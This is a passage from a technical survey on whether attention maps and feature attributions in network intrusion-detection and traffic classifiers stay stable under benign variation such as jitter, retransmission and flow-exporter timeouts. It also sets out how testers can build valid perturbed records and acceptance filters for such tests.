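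The guided model is the best evidence for the defence. If the trained weights were arbitrary, they should not help a second network with a different design. They did help, except on the anaemia notes, where the adversarial weights worked as well as the trained ones (0.932 against 0.931). The trained adversary, however, partly supports Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, it changed the predictions by only 0.014 on average, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its weights and the original's was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

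Both papers therefore accept that very different weights can accompany nearly the same prediction. They disagree about what this implies, and the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that weights may still offer a plausible rationale, but that anyone who wants the one faithful account of a decision should hesitate to rely on them.

For someone testing a traffic classifier, the main limitation is that neither paper measured how the weights respond to a change in the input. Jain and Wallace deleted words but recorded only the effect on the output. Their substitution tests altered the weights directly, and Wiegreffe and Pinter altered the weights or the training. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, also varied the training and reported that on average 40–60% of the most important units differed between seeds.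 These experiments show that the weights can change, but not how often a small change in the input changes them. The equal-weights test is still a simple first check on a traffic model, because if the classifier does just as well with equal weights, its attention map can explain little about the classification.

### Attention under changed inputs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, measured how attention weights respond to changes in the input. They tested ordinary attention in recurrent networks and in BERT, a language transformer, on four text-classification datasets. When they added slight random noise to the embedding of a single word, the attention weights diverged from the originals by 0.002 to 0.060. When they replaced one random word with its closest synonym, a test they ran only on BERT, the divergence was 0.315 to 0.628, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

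Hu and colleagues didn't restrict their synonym test to cases in which the class stayed the same. In their own illustration, changing "film" to "movie" and "horrible" to "terrible" turned a prediction of 99.9% negative into one of 59.2% positive, even though the attention weights diverged by only 0.012. Their averages for the change in the prediction are also hard to interpret. They report it as a total variation distance, which can't exceed 1 under the definition that Jain and Wallace use, yet their values for ordinary attention run from about 1.8 to 23. The tests are good evidence that small changes to a text can redistribute attention, but weak evidence that this happens while the prediction stays the same.

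SEAT, short for "stable and explainable attention", replaces the ordinary attention weights. Hu and colleagues train it to meet three conditions: its predictions stay close to the original model's, its most heavily weighted words largely match the original's, and small perturbations of its weights have little effect on the prediction. In the synonym test, its weights diverged by no more than 0.000011, and its F1 was at most 0.005 below that of ordinary attention. However, weights that were the same for every text would diverge even less, so the value of this result depends on how well the second condition keeps the weights informative.

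These studies all predate 2025 and used language models that are now old. More recent research has extended the work to other models and kinds of data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added noise to recordings of brain activity and compared the attention maps of two transformers. REVE's maps shifted progressively from layer to layer and became almost uniform at the highest noise level, while NeuroRVQ's were more stable. As with the two GPT-2 heads, stability depended on the particular model, so a tester can't assume that a transformer's attention maps will be stable.

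Attention can also stay nearly the same while the outcome changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model instructed not to use a certain word. The model's average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 both when it avoided the word and when it used it, and its average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 and 0.011, respectively. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that doesn't directly indicate how the model uses the information. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses shifts in attention to diagnose the effect of altered prompts but doesn't treat these shifts as causes, because the output also depends on the value vectors and on later stages of the model.

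### Attention maps in traffic models

In *Take Package as Language*, Huang (2024) adapts GPT-2 to classify packets and presents visualising attention weights as a way to make the model more interpretable, though he calls this part of the work preliminary. His model reads each digit of every packet field as a separate token, with the digits in reverse order. If a field increases from 999 to 1000, the tokens 9, 9, 9 become 0, 0, 0, 1, and every later token shifts by one position. An increase of 0.1% therefore replaces all the tokens that an attention map would show for that field.

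In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Explanation in Network Traffic with Transformers*, Kummerow, Abrha and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to reconstruct sequences of normal packets, so that a poor reconstruction suggests an attack. To explain a detection, they suppressed or amplified individual attention weights inside the model. This comes closer to measuring influence than a plain attention map does, because a weight the model doesn't need should receive little credit.

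To check the explanations, experts marked the relevant parts of 28 samples, 10 normal and 18 from attempts to guess passwords for file-transfer and remote-login services. In one comparison, the method's agreement with the experts was 54.6% on the attacks and 22.3% on the normal samples, against 18.6% and 7.4% for Integrated Gradients. In another, it was 69.5% and 24.3%, against 19.4% and 6.0%. The sample is small, and the method's two attack scores are the highest from a sweep over its suppression settings, so tuning may explain some of its lead.

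Agreement with experts is evidence that a method is correct on one version of each sample. A method could score 54.6% on both the original packets and a slightly delayed copy while highlighting different packets in each. Averages over many flows, such as *Traffic-MoE*'s attention maps, can also look steady even if the weights within individual flows vary. *Attention Augmented GNN RNN-Attention Models* proposes raising alerts only above an attention threshold, and such alerts depend on those individual weights. With a threshold of 0.5, the first packet in the three-packet example would trigger an alert at its original weight of 0.73. After the retransmission, its weight would be 0.42 and no packet would trigger an alert.

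The stability experiments described above used text, arithmetic and brain signals, so they don't show how often jitter (variation in packet delay), loss or retransmission changes a traffic classifier's attention weights while it still returns the right class. The results from text may not apply to traffic, because a synonym replaces one word and leaves the others in place, whereas a retransmission lengthens the sequence and changes the gaps between packets.

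A direct test would apply prediction-preserving perturbations to recorded flows that one trained model classifies correctly. It would have to match packets between the original and perturbed flows before comparing their weights. In the retransmission example, the first packet's weight drops sharply from 0.73 to 0.42, but the packet and its copy together receive 0.84, a modest gain.

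## What unstable explanations cost analysts and automated defences

Testing an explanation starts with deciding what people or programs will use it for, because a change that is harmless in one use can cause problems in another. In the camera example, a dashboard that listed the top two features without their order would look the same before and after the retransmission, but one that showed only the top feature would change.

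### Alert triage

If the camera's two records each raise an alert, an analyst who groups alerts by their top-ranked feature would file them separately and might investigate the same infection twice.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. Fifteen of the 18 expected highlighted features, one of four kinds of explanation the interviewers described, to be helpful, although only three had come across them in a security tool. Seven said they would use highlighted features to check whether the model was correct, for example by comparing its reasons with their own expertise. One analyst said that seeing the same pattern highlighted repeatedly would reveal repeated attempts at an attack. That would work only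 if similar attacks produced similar explanations.

Participants also worried about wrong explanations. A security engineer feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. A manager didn't know anyone who reacts to an alert without investigating it first, which would limit the damage. Another engineer would investigate if a model let some packets through and later flagged identical ones, but in that case the decision itself changes. Mink and colleagues report no concerns about explanations that change while the decision stays the same.

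*An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning* (2020) observed six US Navy analysts as they used two machine-learning tools on a large, isolated test network. Mink and colleagues cite missing documentation and inconsistent interface design among the problems it revealed, but they do not list unstable explanations.

Most experiments on how people respond to inconsistency come from outside security. Wang, Zhou and colleagues designed a user study of how trust varies with the robustness of explanations, in which the task was predicting students' performance. *One vs. Many* (2024) examined how people perceive a language model that gives several, possibly inconsistent, answers to the same question. In a controlled experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when the explanations were inconsistent.

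None of these studies measured security analysts' trust after an explanation changed but the decision did not. The effect on trust is largely an assumption in the security literature. According to *SoK* (2022), security researchers adopted explanations to increase practitioners' trust, so unstable explanations may well reduce it. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, where they measured the repeatability of attributions and left the benefit to analysts for a separate evaluation.

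### Blocking rules

A program that acts on explanations lacks the expertise to question them. In *xNIDS*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) address the problem that an operator can't tell from a detector's score and label whether to block one flow or the whole host, and hesitates to act because mistakes have serious consequences. According to the summary in *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024), their system identifies the features critical to a decision and generates defence rules from them.

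A simplified, hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. A rule generator takes the top feature of an alert and blocks all flows on the same side of a threshold as the flagged flow. It runs on 1,000 flows, 10 of which belong to an attack.

| Top feature | Rule | Attack flows blocked | Benign flows blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Block flows above 100 packets per second | 10 of 10 | 4 of 990 |
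| IAT | Block flows with a mean gap below 10 milliseconds | 10 of 10 | 4 of 990 |
| Mean packet size | Block flows with a mean below 100 bytes | 10 of 10 | 200 of 990 |

If a delay swaps the ranks of Rate and IAT, the rule changes but still blocks nearly the same flows, because the two features are largely redundant. If mean packet size takes first place, the rule also blocks domain-name lookups and other short exchanges.

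The top feature can also determine how much traffic a rule blocks. If that feature is the number of connections the camera opened in the past minute, a rule generator might block the camera entirely, including its legitimate video uploads. If it is the destination port, the generator might block only that port, even though the detector's label is "attack" in both cases. A tester should run the rules from both explanations over recorded traffic and count the flows they treat differently. Comparing feature names instead would exaggerate the harm of the first swap and might understate the harm of the others.

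A bad rule also lasts longer than a misleading alert, because it applies to every later flow until someone removes it. One manager in Mink and colleagues' study estimated that even good hand-written signatures last only 30 to 90 days, but that is a long time for a bad rule to block the wrong traffic. The same manager wanted tools to name the addresses and ports to block, but considered such advice riskier than a general explanation. Another manager wanted a human to make the final decision.

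*IDSForge* (2026) learns upper and lower bounds on the features of each server's benign traffic and uses them directly as detection rules, instead of deriving rules from a feature ranking. The rule that raises an alert is also its explanation, so the detector and explainer cannot disagree, but a delay could still change which bound a malicious flow violates.

### Shifts in explanations as a sign of drift

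Some systems use changes in explanations as information. *E2D2* (Nugraha and Bauschert, 2026), for example, uses them to detect drift. Its detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct benign records. The autoencoder gives a high anomaly score to records it reconstructs poorly, and an explainer attributes this score to 20 features.

The system groups records into windows of 500, each of which shares half its records with the one before. For each feature j in window t, it compares the median attribution μₜ[j] with a benign reference μ₀[j] from the first five windows:

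zₜ[j] = (μₜ[j] − μ₀[j]) / m₀[j]

Here m₀[j] is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature's attributions vary in the reference. In the default configuration, the system averages the five largest absolute values of z to get a drift score. It raises an alarm if

drift score > median + 2 × median absolute deviation

where both quantities on the right come from the drift scores of the reference period. The more the explanations vary in benign traffic, the higher the threshold.

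Nugraha and Bauschert simulated four kinds of drift in five datasets. The default configuration flagged 88% of the windows with drift and about 45% of those without it. If benign drift scores followed a normal distribution and the system knew their median and spread exactly, only about 9% would exceed the threshold. Explanations probably vary less across the five reference windows, which cover 1,500 records, than across benign traffic in general. These windows also define the reference, which tends to lower their own drift scores.

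The best configuration had a similar false-alarm rate, 45.3 per 100 windows. Requiring three consecutive windows above 1.25 times the threshold reduced this to 29.6, while the detection rate fell only from 95.0% to 93.2%. Nugraha and Bauschert selected this filter after comparing several, so it may do less well on new traffic. A method based on principal component analysis monitors the features directly, without explanations. It did slightly better, with 25.1 false alarms per 100 windows and a detection rate of 95.1%.

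E2D2 has the advantage of identifying the features behind a shift. One or two features accounted for 88–93% of the measured change. When Nugraha and Bauschert gradually altered five features, the system identified 1.4 on average, and its overlap with the altered set was 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.28 for a list that short. After an abrupt benign change, it identified two features with an overlap of 0.22 out of a possible 0.40, so some of the identified features were wrong.

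A lasting change in benign traffic justifies a drift alarm because engineers may need to retrain the detector, but a brief burst of retransmissions usually doesn't.

### Shifts in explanations as a sign of attack

In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) look for shifts that reveal deliberate manipulation. They trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, to sort sequences of five flow records into ten classes. They then altered the test data slightly in the direction that increased each model's error. Accuracy fell from 96% to 61% for the LSTM and to 51% for the GRU.

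To detect the manipulation, they computed SHAP attributions for the original input x and the altered input x′ and averaged the absolute differences over all F features:

D(x) = (1/F) Σⱼ |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|

They also measured how many of the top features the two explanations shared. Their rule raises an alarm if D is high or the overlap is low.

In their test on 100 pairs, the attack altered every sample. They called a sample "adversarial" if the model's class changed and "normal" if it did not. The test therefore compared explanation shifts with and without a change of class, and the two groups overlapped considerably. Given one random sample from each group, the rule scored the adversarial one higher 82% of the time for the LSTM and 75% for the GRU. A logistic regression on several measures of the shift raised these figures to 88% and 87%.

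On 2,000 samples, the rule caught 72% of the adversarial cases for the LSTM and 71% for the GRU, with false-alarm rates of 15% and 14%. The published rates imply that 37% of the samples counted as adversarial for the LSTM and 47% for the GRU. In the main test, the attack changed the class of the same shares of samples, so the "normal" samples here were very probably altered ones that kept their class. The false-alarm rates would then apply to those samples, not to untouched traffic.

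That makes them relevant to benign variation, but only as a rough guide, because Maseno and colleagues chose the alterations to mislead the model. If ordinary variation set off the LSTM's alarm equally often, then among 100,000 flows, 100 of them manipulated, the system would raise about 15,400 false alarms and 72 correct ones. Maseno and colleagues recommend the signal only as a supplement that helps analysts prioritise suspicious inputs.

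A more basic difficulty is that D requires the original input, whereas a monitor on a live network has only the flow that arrives. If it had both, it could run the classifier on each and check whether the class had changed, without computing attributions. E2D2 avoids this problem by comparing each window with earlier traffic.

Benign instability sets a minimum false-alarm rate for any alarm of this kind at a given detection rate, because some benign variations shift explanations as much as attacks do. In an invented example, benign variation shifts explanations by 1.0 on average and attacks shift them by 2.0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Catching 90% of the attacks requires a threshold of about 1.36, which 24% of the benign variations exceed. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If benign variation shifted explanations by only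 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same threshold would produce false alarms for about 0.03% of the variations.

### Do feature rankings have any practical value?

In their 2024 critique, Subasi and colleagues concluded that feature-based explanations have no tangible practical value for security experts. They cite the effects of retraining and correlated features, along with what they call cross-explanations. For these, they trained a new decision tree on only the three features that one model or explainer ranked highest. They called the features transferable if the tree's Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect classification, 0 for guessing) was at least 0.95. Only one of five feature sets met this threshold on the 5G data, and four of eleven did on UDPLag.

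They also argue that an analyst who learns that the top features were the minimum idle time and the standard deviation of packet length still doesn't know what to do after an attack. They recommend research on counterfactual explanations, which identify the changes that would alter the classification, and on prototypes, which compare a record with typical examples.

Subasi and colleagues compared different models, explainers and training runs. They did not compare one trained model's explanations before and after a small change in the traffic. Their results are a good reason not to present one model's global ranking as a fact about an attack, but they don't show that an analyst who uses one fixed model will see its explanations change from alert to alert. Cross-explanations test whether three features are enough for a different model, so a ranking can fail that test and still describe the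 original model correctly.

They also did not ask any practitioners. Most of Mink and colleagues' participants expected highlighted features to be useful, either for checking the model or for understanding an event, and neither purpose requires the ranking to recommend an action. Because these are expectations rather than measured benefits, they weaken the critique but do not refute it. The participants did support the critique's complaint about usefulness. One compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine light" and wanted to know which actions to take.

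Researchers have since tried to make explanations more useful in practice. In *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) aim to match explanations to analysts' domain knowledge. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) follows the critique's recommendation by generating counterfactuals and summarising them as rules for defence.

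Counterfactuals can be unstable too. If either a lower rate or a larger packet size would make a flow look benign, a small delay can alter which of those changes is smaller. As for rules, Mink and colleagues found that analysts struggle with complex ones that someone else wrote. Changing the form of an explanation doesn't remove the need to test its stability.

### When distrust is justified

Less trust can be beneficial, as it was when Kim and colleagues measured reduced reliance on wrong answers. An analyst who notices that a short delay reorders the features has good reason to stop treating the ranking as a property of the attack. The reordering alone is a poor reason to reject the classification, which may be correct with and without the delay.

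Stable explanations can also deserve distrust. In Subasi and colleagues' 5G decision trees, sTtl, the time-to-live value of the sender's packets, was one of the two features that always ranked highest. This value depends on the sender's operating system and on how many routers the packets have crossed, so the models may partly have learned which machines in the testbed launched the attacks. A consistently high ranking for such a feature gives an engineer a reason to investigate the model, but a test that rewarded only stability would miss the problem.

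A tester can decide in advance which changes count as failures for each use:

| Use of the explanation | Harmful change | Tolerable change |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | The displayed features change enough to suggest a different investigation | Displayed features swap places, or one replaces another with nearly the same meaning, such as IAT for Rate |
| Checking the model | A feature that the model relies on disappears from the explanation | The explanation changes because the model's behaviour does, as at a threshold in a tree |
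| Writing blocking rules | The new rule blocks different hosts or many more benign flows | The wording changes but the rule blocks nearly the same flows |
| Detecting drift | A brief disturbance pushes a whole window over the alarm threshold | Individual records shift but the window's drift score stays below the threshold |
| Detecting manipulation | Benign variation shifts the explanation as far as an attack does | Benign shifts stay well below those that attacks cause |

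## Choosing test variations that a real network could produce

After deciding which changes in an explanation count as failures, the tester alters recorded traffic in ways that ordinary network conditions could. If no network could produce the altered record, a change in its explanation is poor evidence of what an analyst will see.

### Sources of benign variation

Some variation arises in the network and some at the monitoring point:

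| Source | What the monitor records | Features that move |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | The same packets at slightly different times | Minimum, maximum and spread of the gaps; duration and rate if the first or last packet shifts |
| Loss beyond the monitor | The original packet and the resent copy | Packet count, total bytes, mean size, duration, rate |
| Loss before the monitor | Only the resent copy, late and often out of order | Gaps and packet order, but not counts |
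| Reordering | The same packets in another order | Positions in a sequence and gaps, but not totals |
| Late start | No opening packets | Counts, totals, duration, flags from the opening handshake |
| One visible direction | Only the client's or only the server's packets | Every statistic of the missing direction, and the totals |
| Packet sampling | A fraction of the packets | Counts and totals fall, gaps grow |
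| Timeout settings | One conversation as several records | Duration, counts, totals |

A simulated variation does not always resemble the real one it represents. *Robust Lightweight IoT Device Fingerprinting Under Network Traffic Anomalies* (2026) uses dropped packets to represent congestion or an unstable wireless link. But in a TCP connection the sender resends lost packets, so a trace with packets simply deleted looks more like incomplete capture. The paper also injects spoofed packets, which a test of benign variation should leave out.

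An exporter, the program that builds flow records, closes a record when it sees TCP's FIN flag or when a timeout expires, as *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023) explains, and denial-of-service traffic typically carries no FIN. An idle timeout closes a record after a silence, and an active timeout closes it after a maximum duration even if packets are still arriving. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) gives 5 to 30 minutes as typical for the active timeout. The Czech research network in *CESNET-TimeSeries24* (2024) uses an active timeout of 5 minutes and an idle timeout of 65 seconds. A 12-minute video call would become three records with a 5-minute active timeout but stay as one with a 30-minute timeout. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) sets both timeouts to 10 seconds,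 which would split the same call into about 72 records.

Network conditions and exporter settings can also interact. If a device sends a packet every 64 seconds, a two-second delay to one packet stretches the gap before it past the 65-second limit, and the exporter starts a new record. Sampling can disrupt short flows just as much. An exporter that samples one packet in ten keeps, on average, one packet of the camera's 10-packet conversation, which leaves no gaps to measure.

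### A single delayed packet

Suppose five packets pass the monitor at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds, and the network then delays one of them by 5 milliseconds.

| Feature | Original | Third packet late | Fifth packet late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps (ms) | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 15, 5, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 15 |
| Duration (ms) | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Packets per second | 125 | 125 | 111 |
| Mean gap (ms) | 10 | 10 | 11.25 |
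| Minimum gap (ms) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Maximum gap (ms) | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Variance (ms²) | 0 | 12.5 | 4.69 |
| Standard deviation (ms) | 0 | 3.54 | 2.17 |

When the third packet is late, one gap grows by 5 and the next shrinks by 5, so the mean, the duration and the rate stay the same. The standard deviation is √((0² + 5² + 5² + 0²)/4) = 3.54. This is the population formula, which divides by the number of gaps; dividing by one less gives 4.08.

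For any delay d of the third packet up to 10 milliseconds,

minimum = 10 − d, maximum = 10 + d, standard deviation = d/√2

so a single number determines all three features. At d = 12 the third packet arrives after the fourth, the gaps become 10, 20, 2 and 8, and jitter has turned into reordering.

Independent noise on each feature cannot reproduce this pattern. In the original record, the minimum, mean and maximum all equal 10. If a tester adds a separate random number to each, drawn from the same distribution, the three results are in the right order only one time in six. Noise in proportion to each feature's value leaves a standard deviation of zero unchanged, although the delay moves that feature from 0 to 3.54. Even a record with its values in the right order may be impossible. For example, with a minimum of 9 and a maximum of 11, the population standard deviation cannot exceed 1, half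 the range.

Adding noise to each feature independently can distort the explanation. Suppose a tree ensemble has one threshold where the standard deviation of the gaps between packets is 2 milliseconds and another where the maximum gap is 12 milliseconds. Any delay of the third packet that pushes the standard deviation over its threshold also pushes the maximum gap over its own. Independent noise can push only the standard deviation over, and the attributions would then shift in a way that delaying the packet could never cause.

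### Rules that a valid record must obey

A program can check each altered record against rules such as these:

- minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum, for packet sizes and for gaps, overall and in each direction
- variance = standard deviation²
- standard deviation ≤ (maximum − minimum)/2, under the population formula
- total bytes = forward bytes + backward bytes
- bytes per second = total bytes / duration
- packet counts and flag counts are whole numbers
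- a flow with no backward packets has the exporter's value for "absent", often zero, in every backward statistic
- a flow that does not use TCP has no TCP flags

The rules matter because many features summarize the same packets. CICFlowMeter, a widely used exporter, adds 80 statistics to each flow, mainly means, standard deviations, maxima and minima, according to *Network Traffic Classification based on Single Flow Time Series Analysis* (2023). Knowledge of the protocol can also help check the attributions themselves, as in the protocol-aware audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues.

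A tester should run the rules on unaltered records first. If those records fail, either the rule doesn't fit the exporter or a field has an unexpected meaning. In an early version of their data, Sharma and colleagues found 11,985 rows with a protocol number of 0 because a script had failed to read the field. The rule about TCP flags would have rejected any TCP flows among them. The rules also need some tolerance for rounding. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a 2026 paper by Espindola, Santin and colleagues from the Brazilian security symposium SBSeg, allowed a discrepancy of 0.001 plus 0.00001 times the largest value in the comparison.

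### Altering the record or altering the packets

Adding noise to the flow record has the advantage of being quick and needing no packet trace. Sharma and colleagues report that the convenient tables for CICIoT2023, the dataset Tolay used, contain no addresses, ports or timestamps, and that the version that allows flows to be grouped takes up 548 gigabytes.

Most records produced by altering flow features may be impossible. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) altered up to 42 features of attack flows from a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. After each change, he clipped values to the range of the training data, rounded whole-number features and put every minimum, mean and maximum back in order. He then checked eight identities that held for every clean test flow, such as the one for bytes per second. Depending on the method and the size of the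 change, 74% to 93% of the altered flows violated at least one identity. With the smallest changes, at most about 18% for a typical feature, 74% to 81% still did.

Checking the classification would not have caught these records, so validity needs a separate check. Random changes of the same sizes left the random forest's detection rate at 100.0% and XGBoost's at 99.9%.

One compromise is to alter a few basic quantities and recompute everything that depends on them. Zaro repeated his attacks with all eight identities recomputed after every step, and detection rates barely changed. That result doesn't show that attributions would change as little, and Zaro acknowledges that recomputing the identities doesn't guarantee that some sequence of packets could produce the record. For example, a record could describe a flow with three packets, 300 bytes in total, a minimum packet size of 60 bytes and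 a maximum of 1,000. Its mean of 100 bytes is correct, but a 300-byte flow can't contain a 1,000-byte packet.

Altering the packets and letting the exporter compute a new record is more reliable than altering the flow record directly. Espindola and colleagues examined both approaches on denial-of-service traffic from the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They first altered flow records to mislead a neural network and applied eight consistency checks. The network had originally detected 4,788 of the records. At the largest setting, at least 95% of these failed one or more checks when the attack changed volume features, alone or together with timing features. When the attack changed only timing features, 3% failed with one attack method and 36% with the other.

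The low figures for timing are weaker evidence than they look, because only one of the eight checks covers timing, and only in flows without backward packets. The other seven concern bytes and packet sizes. A record of a two-way flow would pass all eight even if its minimum gap exceeded its maximum gap.

When Espindola and colleagues instead changed timestamps or packet lengths in the trace and extracted the records again, every record passed, at every size of change they tried. Correlations between features were also more stable across records. Of 219 pairs of features with a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, none reversed sign, whereas 60 to 66 did under the direct attacks that included timing. This comparison is only indicative, because the two sets of changes were not equally strong. The perfect pass rate is close to a mathematical necessity, because an exporter that computes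 the minimum and the mean from the same packets cannot produce a minimum above the mean. It is good evidence that re-extraction keeps a record consistent with itself, but a consistent record can still be unrealistic, for example if a tester multiplies every gap between packets by 100.

Re-extraction creates a problem of its own, which is how to match the old record with the new one. Espindola and colleagues could not pair them, because changes in timestamps can alter how the exporter groups packets and their datasets had no stable identifiers. They could compare the two sets only as wholes, which is not enough for a test of explanation stability. A tester can avoid this by working on one conversation at a time:

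1. Extract the unaltered packets of one conversation, run the exporter and confirm that it reproduces the stored record.
2. Alter the packets and run the same version of the exporter with the same settings.
3. Pair the two records by addresses, ports, protocol and start time, keeping any of these that the model doesn't use out of its inputs.
4. If the exporter now produces two records instead of one, count the case separately instead of choosing the more convenient half.

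### Simulated jitter, retransmission and partial visibility

*A multimodal and perturbation-aware learning approach for robust traffic classification* (Guarino, Bovenzi and colleagues, *Computer Networks*, 2026) contains the most detailed simulation of such conditions. The researchers tested a neural network that identifies applications from the first 576 bytes of payload and the sizes, directions, time gaps and TCP window sizes of the first 10 packets that carry data. They trained it on clean traffic from three public datasets, then tested it on whole flows that they had altered before extracting the inputs. MIRAGE-19 contains traffic from 40 Android apps, MIRAGE-24 contains traffic from 20, and VPN-16 mixes ordinary and VPN traffic.

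| Simulated condition | Magnitude | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Standard deviation of 1–30% of the dataset's longest gap | At worst −1% on MIRAGE-19; up to +1.8% on MIRAGE-24 |
| Retransmission, both copies visible | 1–30% of packets, resent after 1 second | Under 1% on both MIRAGE datasets; −3.6% to −5.4% on VPN-16 |
| Retransmission, only the resent copy visible | 1–30% of packets, resent after 1 second | Down to −32% on MIRAGE-19 |
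| Opening packets missing | First 1 to 9 packets | Down to −81% on MIRAGE-19 with two missing |
| Only the server's packets visible | 0–30% of these also missing | Down to −82% on MIRAGE-19 |
| Only the client's packets visible | 0–30% of these also missing | −19% to −36% on MIRAGE-24 |

*When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) found a similar pattern with another classifier of encrypted traffic. Duplicating 20% of packets reduced accuracy by at most 1.46 percentage points, while deleting 20% reduced it by up to 9.56. The simulated duplication places each copy immediately after its original, leaving out the wait before a real retransmission. A flow record from such a trace would therefore understate how much retransmission changes the flow's duration and rate.

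Conditions that barely affect accuracy are the most useful for testing explanations, because most altered flows will keep their predicted class. Jitter and visible retransmissions are good candidates. Missing opening packets are less useful because, in encrypted connections, those packets often carry readable details that the classifier needs, such as the server's name. Losing them mostly causes wrong classifications, which leaves relatively few flows in which only the explanation has changed.

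The jitter in this simulation also differs from the delayed packet above. For two packets in the same direction, Guarino and colleagues draw two random delays and use

new gap = old gap + |first delay − second delay|

Because of the absolute value, a gap can grow but never shrink, so the pattern 10, 15, 5, 10 cannot occur. Guarino and colleagues' own derivation, in an appendix, has no absolute value and uses the delays of the two neighbouring packets, so a late packet lengthens one gap and shortens the next. A tester can get this right by adding delays to the packets' arrival times and then recomputing the gaps. Guarino and colleagues also leave the server's reply where it was when a client's request has to be resent, a simplification they chose to stay in line with earlier work.

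### Setting magnitudes from measured traffic

The size of a change is easier to judge in milliseconds and packets than as a percentage. If the longest gap in a dataset is 10 seconds, jitter with a standard deviation of 1% of that gap has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, 20 times the delay in the five-packet example. The best source for these magnitudes is the network where the classifier will run.

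Guarino and colleagues chose loss rates of up to 30% to cover three published levels of severity: low (under 5%), middle (5–20%) and high (over 20%). Their highest retransmission rate, also 30%, matches measurements of small flows in congested networks. Both figures describe bad conditions, so a result at 30% shows little about ordinary conditions. A tester could base the main result on, for example, variations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of local measurements and report anything larger as a stress test. Zaro treated his largest budget as a stress test and excluded it from his robustness score.

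Recording the same traffic at two points measures the variation more directly. Suppose a workstation records packets at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds and a gateway records them at 3, 13, 28, 33 and 43. The constant difference of 3 milliseconds, which may come from distance or unsynchronised clocks, doesn't affect the gaps between packets. The third packet is a further 5 milliseconds late, which changes the gaps on either side of it. Sharma and colleagues say that the ISCX-Tor2016 dataset contains such pairs from a workstation and a gateway, although they had not yet obtained it. With paired captures, a tester can also skip the simulation and compare the explanations of the two real records.

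Loss rates apply to packets, but stability is usually scored per flow. If each packet has a 1% chance of retransmission, about 90% of 10-packet flows contain no retransmissions (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). Their records stay identical, and so do their explanations if the explainer is deterministic. The average stability over all flows would therefore be high even if every altered flow had a new top feature. The tester should report stability for the altered flows only, along with the number of flows altered. Drawing losses independently for each packet is also unrealistic, because real losses tend to come in bursts, which affect fewer flows but affect each of them more.

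### Confirming that the true class is unchanged

An altered conversation usually keeps its label if the endpoints, payloads and purpose stay the same. For example, an infected camera is still infected after a retransmission. The classifier's output cannot show that the label still holds, because the classifier is being tested.

Some classes depend on the features that the test alters. A flood of requests stops being a flood if delays spread it over a day, and a port scan reduced to one visible packet may look the same as a single failed connection. Zaro found 28 flows in his dataset, half benign and half port scans, whose feature values also occurred under another label. For attacks, a tester can set a condition in advance, such as a minimum request rate for a flood or a completed login attempt for password guessing, and check that each altered trace still meets it. Someone who knows the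 traffic should also review a sample of the altered traces.

If a timeout causes the exporter to split the camera's conversation into two records and all the commands fall in the first, it is unclear whether the second should still count as an attack. The safest course is to leave such records out of the main result and report how many there were.

### The acceptance filter

A candidate for the test should pass these checks, in this order:

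1. The classifier is right about the original record.
2. The altered record obeys the validity rules.
3. The true class is unchanged.
4. The classifier gives the altered record the same class.
5. Its confidence stays within a limit that the tester set beforehand.

The last two checks are included because an explanation should change when the classification does, and a large change in confidence also means that the model has responded to something. Without these checks, a low stability score could come from either an unstable model or an unstable explanation.

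Tolay's limit of 0.05 on the change in confidence is a reasonable starting point, but it is much looser in log-odds for confident predictions. A fall from 99.9% to 94.9% lowers the log-odds from 6.9 to 2.9, whereas a fall from 55% to 50% lowers them by only 0.2. XGBoost's SHAP attributions add up in log-odds, so in the first case they have to change by a total of 4. Part of the apparent instability would then reflect a real change in the score. Many classifiers make most of their predictions at high confidence, so a second limit, on the change in log-odds, is worth adding.

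The stability score covers only accepted pairs, so the number of rejected candidates belongs next to it. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 flows with jitter yield 950 accepted pairs, and 1,000 flows without their opening packets yield 180. If the top feature stays the same in 90% of the accepted pairs in both cases, the scores are equal, but an operator would see the same class and the same top feature for 855 of the flows with jitter and only 162 of the others. Counting rejections by reason is also useful, because many invalid records point to a fault in the simulation, while many changes of class point to a fragile classifier. Guarino and colleagues similarly show what share of the test samples each result is based on.

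Redrawing the random change until a candidate passes hides the failed candidates. It also favours small changes, which pass more easily. The tester should therefore fix the number of draws in advance and count every draw, including failures.

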